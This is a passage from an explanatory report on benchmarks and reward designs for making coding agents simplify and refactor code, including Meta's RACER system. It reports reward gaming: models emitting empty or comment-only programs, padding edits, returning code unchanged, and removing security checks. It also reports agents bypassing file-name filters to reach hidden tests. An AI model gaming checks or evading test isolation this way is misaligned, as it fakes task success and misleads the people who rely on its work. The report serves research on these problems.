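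CanItDelete, a benchmark by the same team, avoids this ambiguity because its tasks require only deletions. The 200 tasks come from real commits and were chosen to be difficult. The model gets a whole file and a short request, and has to remove everything the developer removed without changing anything else that matters. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 74% and the weakest of the twelve models on 18%.

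Most models failed mainly by leaving in code they should have deleted, but more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from deleting too much. Even when given the exact lines to remove, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only 80.5% of tasks. A good measure of deletion therefore has to count both errors, because counting only deleted lines would reward a model for removing code that should have stayed.

### Scores on refactoring benchmarks

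SWE-Refactor, the Java benchmark in which empty functions passed the tests, therefore also uses a tool that checks whether the code contains the requested refactoring. Its tasks are 1,099 refactorings made by human developers. The agent GPT-5.1-Codex solved 75.5% of a sample of 200. It solved 82.6% of the tasks with a single operation but only 39.4% (13 of 33) of those that combined operations, such as extracting code into a new function and moving that function elsewhere.

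*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger refactorings, in which the human developers changed an average of 92 files. Each task has about 81 rules describing code patterns that should appear or disappear. An agent's score is the share of rules its code satisfies, or zero if the code breaks the tests.

GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% with detailed instructions, but only 7.9% when given just a short phrase naming the area to improve. Writing a plan first raised the lower score to 15.1%. The score reached 20.6% when the model wrote several plans and a judge with access to the human solution picked the plan closest to it.

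The rules reward agreement with one human team, so an agent could score low even if its refactoring was just as good. But some of the agents' choices were clearly poor, such as fixing a typo in a class name while ignoring the larger problem, or adding a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. *REFINE* (2026) cites another benchmark, SmellBench, in which agents also struggled to understand design across several parts of a program.

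Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* falls between these extremes. Its 70 refactoring tasks specify what to restructure but leave the details to the agent. The agent has to pass the tests and meet every essential item on a checklist that experts wrote and an AI model grades. Most models pass the tests on 65% to 75% of tasks, but they differ much more on the checklist. Agents often copy logic into a shared module without removing the original, which increases the duplication they were meant to reduce.

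| Benchmark | What the agent gets | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Refactor | A named operation on one function | 75.5% | GPT-5.1-Codex |
| CodeTaste | Detailed instructions | 69.6% | GPT-5.2 |
| CodeTaste | An area to improve | 7.9% | GPT-5.2 |
| SWE Atlas | A general description | 54.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| CanItDelete | A request to delete code | 79.0% | Claude Opus 4.8 |

These scores are from July 2026 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. On a subset of SWE Atlas, the scores of Anthropic's Opus models rose from under 20% to 45% in eight months. The weakest result in the table is also one of the oldest, because LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard has no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.2.

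RefactorBench, an older set of 100 Python tasks, checks the structure of the new code. According to Thillen and colleagues, it doesn't run the program to check its behavior. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) tests recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on refactoring that makes code faster. Faster code can be harder to change, so a high score on this benchmark wouldn't show that an agent simplifies code well.

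### RACER, Meta's refactoring agent

Meta uses an agent system called RACER to find, carry out and submit cleanup work across the company's codebase. It doesn't depend on a model's own judgment about what needs refactoring. Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. Existing tools list candidates, such as functions with high cyclomatic complexity, unused C++ code, quality warnings and outdated interfaces.
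2. RACER or an engineer picks a task, and a coding agent follows one of more than 500 sets of instructions.
3. The agent compiles and revises its code until it has improved the target measure, or gives up.
4. An automatic grader and a second agent check the result, and Meta's usual builds and tests run.
5. A human engineer accepts, edits or rejects the change.

The human review matters because an agent can lower cyclomatic complexity per function by splitting functions. Review also limits how much RACER can do. Mockus and colleagues describe a "wall of diffs" ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change), and RACER takes each reviewer's queue into account when it assigns work.

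Of the RACER changes that Meta merged, 35% went in without human edits, although the counts in the paper's own table imply 38%. The paper doesn't report how many proposed changes reviewers rejected, so neither figure is an acceptance rate. Engineers spent much less time on RACER's changes than on their own:

| Type of change | Average engineer time per change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary change by a person | 100% |
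| Cleanup by a person | 76% |
| RACER change that a person edited | 34% |
| RACER change merged without edits | 4% |

The unedited changes were probably the easiest ones, so the 4% exaggerates the saving on any given task. The paper's estimates imply that RACER saved roughly 35% to 45% of the time the changes would have taken by hand, after subtracting the work of building it. This leaves out computing costs and assumes that engineers would otherwise have done the work. If they would have left much of it undone, Meta got a cleaner codebase but saved less time.

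Mockus and colleagues also tested whether the cleanup reduced the time engineers spent on later changes, which few studies of agents attempt. They compared the time spent on each change before and after refactoring, both for files that RACER had refactored and for files that people had refactored. After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change, that time fell by about 18% for the human-refactored files and about 22% for RACER's.

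RACER's refactoring therefore seems to have been at least as useful as human refactoring, though it may have picked files that were easier to improve. The comparison doesn't show that either kind helped, because it included no unrefactored files. Better tools or simpler tasks could have caused the whole 18% drop. The follow-up lasted only two months and didn't measure defects, so it could easily have missed the deletion of code that runs once a year.

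## Training agents to simplify code

Researchers have trained small models to make smaller edits and to write code that triggers fewer static-analysis warnings. None of this work shows that the resulting software is easier to maintain. The most direct test would be to base the reward on the results of later tasks done on the agent's code, but this seems to have only been proposed.

| Signal added to the test reward | Evidence so far |
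|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of an edit | Small models make smaller edits and pass about as many tests |
| Static-analysis reward | Fewer warnings, but mixed evidence that people rate the code higher |
| Grader with written criteria or reviewers' past decisions | In use, with little published evidence on maintainability |
| Deletion and refactoring tasks | An early experiment on one type of refactoring; deletion seems untested |
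| Success and cost of later tasks | Proposed only |

### Penalties on size and complexity

The simplest way to discourage extra code is to subtract something for every line:

reward = test result − weight × lines of code

The test result is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tidied delivery-fee function has 9 lines, and a careful developer might add two more that report an error when an order has no weight. An agent could also squeeze the three fee rules into one line:

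```python
def delivery_fee(o):
    return o.items and 5*(not o.is_member)+10*(o.weight>20) or 0
```

This version returns the same fees but is much harder to read. A tool that ignores "and" and "or" gives it a cyclomatic complexity of 1, compared with 4 for the readable version, so a complexity penalty would also favor the harder-to-read version.

| Version | Lines | Tests | Reward, weight 0.01 | Reward, weight 0.2 |
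|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, reports missing weights | 11 | Pass | 0.89 | −1.2 |
| Readable | 9 | Pass | 0.91 | −0.8 |
| Squeezed into one line | 2 | Pass | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Always returns 0 | 2 | Fail | −0.02 | −0.4 |

With the larger weight, a function that doesn't work scores higher than both readable versions. The smaller weight fixes that, but the cryptic version still scores highest, and the agent still loses points for including the error check because no test covers it.

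Giving length a tiny weight doesn't solve this, because GRPO divides each score by the spread of rewards in the group. If every attempt passes, their rewards differ only because of length, so a weight of 0.001 favors the shortest attempt as strongly as a weight of 0.2.

A safer design penalizes only what exceeds a known good solution. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 4,141 working programs, so they knew the smallest fix for each. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on this reward:

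reward = 0.1 − excess edit if the tests pass, and −0.2 if they fail

The excess edit is roughly the share of the code that the model changed minus the share that the known fix changes. A working repair with an excess edit above 0.3 scores below a failed one. The table shows results on types of bug not in the training data.

| Reward | Repairs that pass | Excess edit | Added cognitive complexity |
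|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |

Penalizing edit size reduced excess editing without lowering the model's general coding score. On real Java bugs, the excess edit fell from 0.114 to 0.060 with almost no change in the pass rate, although the model fixed only about 7% of the bugs. Directly penalizing cognitive complexity produced slightly more complex code than training on tests alone. Zhu and colleagues think the measure is too coarse for repairs of a line or two.

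However, a small edit can leave code more complex than it needs to be. In the original delivery-fee function, the smallest edit that raises the surcharge for heavy parcels changes two numbers. Merging the two weight tests first would help the next developer, but it changes more lines and so gets a lower reward. A model that fully learns to keep edits small will add less clutter but also leave existing clutter alone.

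It may also learn to do nothing. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to edit Rust functions, and multiplied the two parts of the reward instead of adding them:

reward = test score × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × size of the model's edit ÷ size of the developer's edit)

Edit size is the number of characters changed plus one, multiplied by the number of lines changed plus one. The test score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for old tests that still pass, and up to 0.4 for new tests that pass. Training roughly halved the size of the model's edits and raised its pass rate on code written by every model except itself. But the trained model returned the code unchanged in about 20% of cases, and it often renamed an item in one place but not in the rest of the function.

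The formula may explain this. Leaving the old code alone scores about 0.6 if it still builds and passes its old tests. A perfect edit scores 0.75 if it is the same size as the developer's, but only 0.6 if it has about 40% more characters and lines. Giving no credit for old tests unless a new test passes would close this loophole.

Conversely, rewarding a model for making more edits can encourage padding. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a bonus for suggestions with several edits. The model learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments, and users accepted a smaller share of its suggestions.

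### Rewards from static analysis

A static-analysis tool can check code for many faults at once. Yao and colleagues, whose models learned to write unsafe database queries when only tests counted, also trained models on a combined reward:

reward = ½ × (1 if the tool finds no fault, otherwise 0) + ½ × share of tests passed

A type checker served as the measure of maintainability. Training with it raised the share of the largest model's solutions that passed every test with no warnings from 11% to 62%, while training on tests alone raised it only to 12%. The model trained with the type checker also passed as many tests as the one trained on tests alone. This is good evidence that a model can learn a quality its tests don't measure, but adding type labels doesn't make a program simpler.

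If the reward leaves out the tests, a model can earn it without writing working code. In early experiments, models produced empty programs or programs made up of comments, which trigger no warnings. When the researchers trained their smallest model with only the type checker, 99.8% of its solutions had no warnings, but only 4.4% worked. Even the combined formula gives an empty program a reward of 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test and has one warning.

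Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a broader set of checks, which covered complexity, unused code, security and missing documentation. Each finding adds a penalty, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + total penalty)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

The researchers trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 200 problems. People who didn't know which model wrote which answer preferred the code from the quality-trained version of one model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. That version also passed more tests than the one trained without the quality reward. The smallest model got worse, passing 22% of tests instead of 31%.

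The weights may have contributed to that drop. A program with no quality faults that passes no tests scores 0.70, which is higher than the 0.64 for a well-formatted program that passes every test but has one medium fault (a penalty of 2.5). Multiplying quality by the test result would prevent this, because a failing program would then get no reward for quality.

The most demanding comparison was less encouraging. Kadam trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, by rewarding them for passing tests without any warnings. The trained models were compared with a simple alternative in which the untrained model writes four solutions, discards those that fail the visible tests and keeps the one with the fewest warnings. When the trained models also had four attempts, their code had about a third fewer maintainability warnings. But its cognitive complexity was no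 lower, and human ratings were only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error. The training seems mostly to have taught the models to avoid warnings.

Larger agents may respond differently. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes training its model Lumen Outpost with penalties for needless branching, duplication, unused code and departures from a project's conventions. Cosine grades each edit inside a copy of the surrounding codebase, so it can detect a new function that repeats an old one. It reports a gain of 5.6 percentage points on Slop-Bench over the model it started from. The account doesn't include the weights or a comparison with a version trained without the penalties, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalties.

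### Graders that read the code

Some qualities are hard to write as a formula but easy to state in a sentence. For a change to the delivery fees, a team could ask whether the agent used the existing function, kept each rule in one place and avoided unrelated edits. An AI grader answers each question, and the reward becomes:

reward = test result × share of criteria met

*CodeMidas* (2026) cites a similar system, Agentic Rubrics, which scores patches against criteria drawn from the codebase but doesn't run the tests. A grader could instead learn from a project's history to predict whether its reviewers would accept a change.

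An AI grader can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Kadam's grader and one human rater agreed at 0.74, while two human raters agreed at 0.63. Agreement was measured before any model had been trained on the grader's scores. Training pushes a model toward whatever the grader overrates, which might be confident comments or code that merely looks well organized.

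Reviewers' decisions are also very noisy, as METR's study of maintainers showed. Reviewers see a change before anyone has built on it, so they can only guess how maintainable it is, and a grader that copies their decisions copies those guesses too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which discusses practical experience with rewards for coding agents, notes that most current uses of user feedback rely on old interaction logs.

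### Deletion and refactoring as training tasks

The rewards described so far apply to ordinary tasks, where simplifying is a side effect. A developer could also train a model on tasks whose purpose is to simplify code. An early attempt, *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (2024), trained a model to move part of a function into a new one. The reward was the sum of three scores, based on whether the code parsed, whether it compiled, and whether a detection tool found the requested refactoring. None of these scores tested whether the code still behaved the same way, so a refactored delivery function that charged the wrong fee could earn the maximum reward.

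A better reward would multiply three results:

reward = old behavior still works × unwanted code is gone × needed code remains

The last two factors guard against the two errors that CanItDelete counts, deleting too little and deleting too much. Tasks could come from commits in which developers removed a feature or merged duplicate code. Researchers could also make a clean program messy and ask the agent to restore it. Trivedi and Schmitt already have three such pairs of clean and messy codebases.

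A model trained on mess planted in code may learn to spot only the kinds it has practiced on. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model to imitate correct repairs, it fixed 93% of familiar bug types but only 46% of new ones. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 80% and 78%, so the training method may matter as much as the tasks.

The agent also must not be able to change the tests, because the easiest deletion is a failing test or the code that calls it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes suitable precautions for training on bug fixes. The agent's copy of the project leaves out the tests. The grader applies the patch to a fresh copy and ignores any edits to test files, test settings, packaging and code that runs at startup.

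Agents tend to get around weaker barriers to hidden tests and finished code. In their study of complexity reports, Chapados and colleagues first used a filter on file names, which agents routinely bypassed. They later used the operating system to isolate agents on two benchmarks, which blocked every attempt.

When a task involves deleting a feature, some of the visible tests legitimately have to change. If the company stops taking fax orders, the fax tests should be deleted too. Task writers therefore have to decide in advance which tests the deletion makes obsolete, and keep the rest.

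### Crediting a change with what happens next

The rewards above all judge code by how it looks or what it does today. A delayed reward would judge it by how much work the next changes take:

1. An agent makes several attempts at a task.
2. A second agent starts from the code of each attempt that passes and tries one or more later tasks, which the first agent never sees.
3. The success and cost of those later tasks become part of the first attempt's reward.

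One possible formula is:

reward = first test result × [1 + *w* × (later success rate − *p* × later cost)]

Here *w* sets how much the future counts, and *p* converts dollars into points. An attempt that fails its own tests scores zero, so the second agent can skip it.

Take the earlier choice between a special case for parcels to islands and a rewrite that puts all surcharges in one table. Suppose the later task is to add a surcharge for fragile parcels, *w* is 1 and each dollar costs 0.1 points:

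| | Special case | Table of surcharges |
|---|---|---|
| First task passes | 90% | 84% |
| Later task succeeds | 70% | 85% |
| Average cost of later task | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Later score | 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64 | 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81 |
| Average reward | 0.90 × 1.64 = 1.48 | 0.84 × 1.81 = 1.52 |

A reward based only on the first tests favors the special case. The delayed reward narrowly favors the table, but it would favor the special case if *w* were below about 0.57. These numbers are invented, and no published training run appears to have used such a reward. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain show that researchers can run the necessary comparisons, but both measured agents without training them.

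The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation required. If an agent makes six attempts at a training task, and a second agent then tries three later tasks four times each, starting from each attempt, the training task needs up to 78 runs instead of six. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could reduce this. Partway through each attempt, an AI model predicted the final test result, and the agent was trained on those predictions. This used 52.7% fewer tokens than full attempts and gave slightly better results. A similar model might learn to predict how later tasks will go, but predicting whether a patch will pass its tests is probably much easier than predicting whether it will make later tasks harder.

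Noise is an equally serious problem. With one later run from each version in the example, the table would look better 25.5% of the time, the special case would look better 10.5% of the time, and they would tie 64% of the time. Real differences may be smaller, and detecting a gap of 5.5 points, as in CodeThread, between two versions of one program would take more than 600 runs of each. Training doesn't have to identify the better version in every pair, since errors average out over many tasks, but learning from such a weak signal is slow. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even ordinary training for software agents suffers from late rewards, resource-intensive grading and unreliable tests.

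Someone also has to choose the later tasks. If the later task is always another surcharge, the agent learns to build tables and settings for changes that most companies will never make, which is also needless complexity. Real project histories provide more realistic sequences of tasks, but their tests may depend on names or structures that the original developers chose, and a model may have memorized the later changes. An agent that can guess the later tasks could also earn the reward by building those features early.

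The choice of second agent matters too. Zhong and colleagues found that four open models made smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 pairings. A reward that always uses the same second agent might favor code that suits that model. Using several models, and sometimes a person, would reduce this risk but raise the cost further.

If inherited bugs cause most later failures, as Pan and colleagues found, a delayed reward might also mainly teach agents to leave fewer bugs rather than to simplify code. That would be useful, but rewarding good structure as well would require later tasks that start from thoroughly tested code and are large enough for structure to matter.

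### Cleanup passes and merge gates

Instead of training the model, a team can guide or check its work on each task. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it adds work to every task. Giving the agent instructions adds the least. Other methods give the agent measurements, choose among several attempts, clean up a finished patch, or block a bad one.

Chapados and colleagues gave agents complexity reports, which kept erosion on SlopCodeBench at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Prompts alone hadn't achieved this, though much of the improvement came from splitting functions. The measurements sometimes added little to general reminders to keep code simple. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminders lowered erosion by 0.38, and adding the complexity figures lowered it by only another 0.05.

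Reports on complexity and test coverage together may also have slightly lowered the share of hidden tests passed on SlopCodeBench. The share was 1.7 points lower with the reports, with an interval for the difference from −3.6 to +0.1. When missing results were counted as zero, it was 4.0 points lower, a statistically significant difference.

Kadam compared two other approaches on short programming tasks. In one, the model writes four solutions and a program picks the one with the fewest warnings among those that pass the visible tests. In the other, the model gets up to three warnings at a time and revises its code, and a gate keeps the revision only if the visible tests pass and the warnings decrease. These are the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b:

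| Method | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | AI grader's score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 29.2 | 3.55 |
| Best of four | 21.8 | 3.92 |
| Revision with a gate | 11.3 | 3.75 |

Revision removed far more warnings, but the grader preferred the best of four, and the same was true for the other three models. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of changes to whole projects, revision also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 75% to 66%. A revision can pass a gate that relies on visible tests and still break something those tests don't cover.

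Adding a static-analysis gate can make code less secure. Kadam cites a study of repeated AI revisions in which such a gate raised the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%, because its rules didn't detect when a model removed protective checks.

Cleanup passes work on the finished patch. *TRIM* (2026) looks for the shortest version of an agent's patch that still does the task, since patches often contain leftovers from approaches the agent abandoned. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes an audit in which the agent reviews its complete patch, justifies each part in one line and removes whatever it can't justify. Unlike a search for the shortest patch that passes the tests, the audit can keep an error check that no test covers, but it can also keep unnecessary code if the agent finds a justification for it. Both methods look only at the new patch, so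 neither would merge new code with an older function it duplicates.
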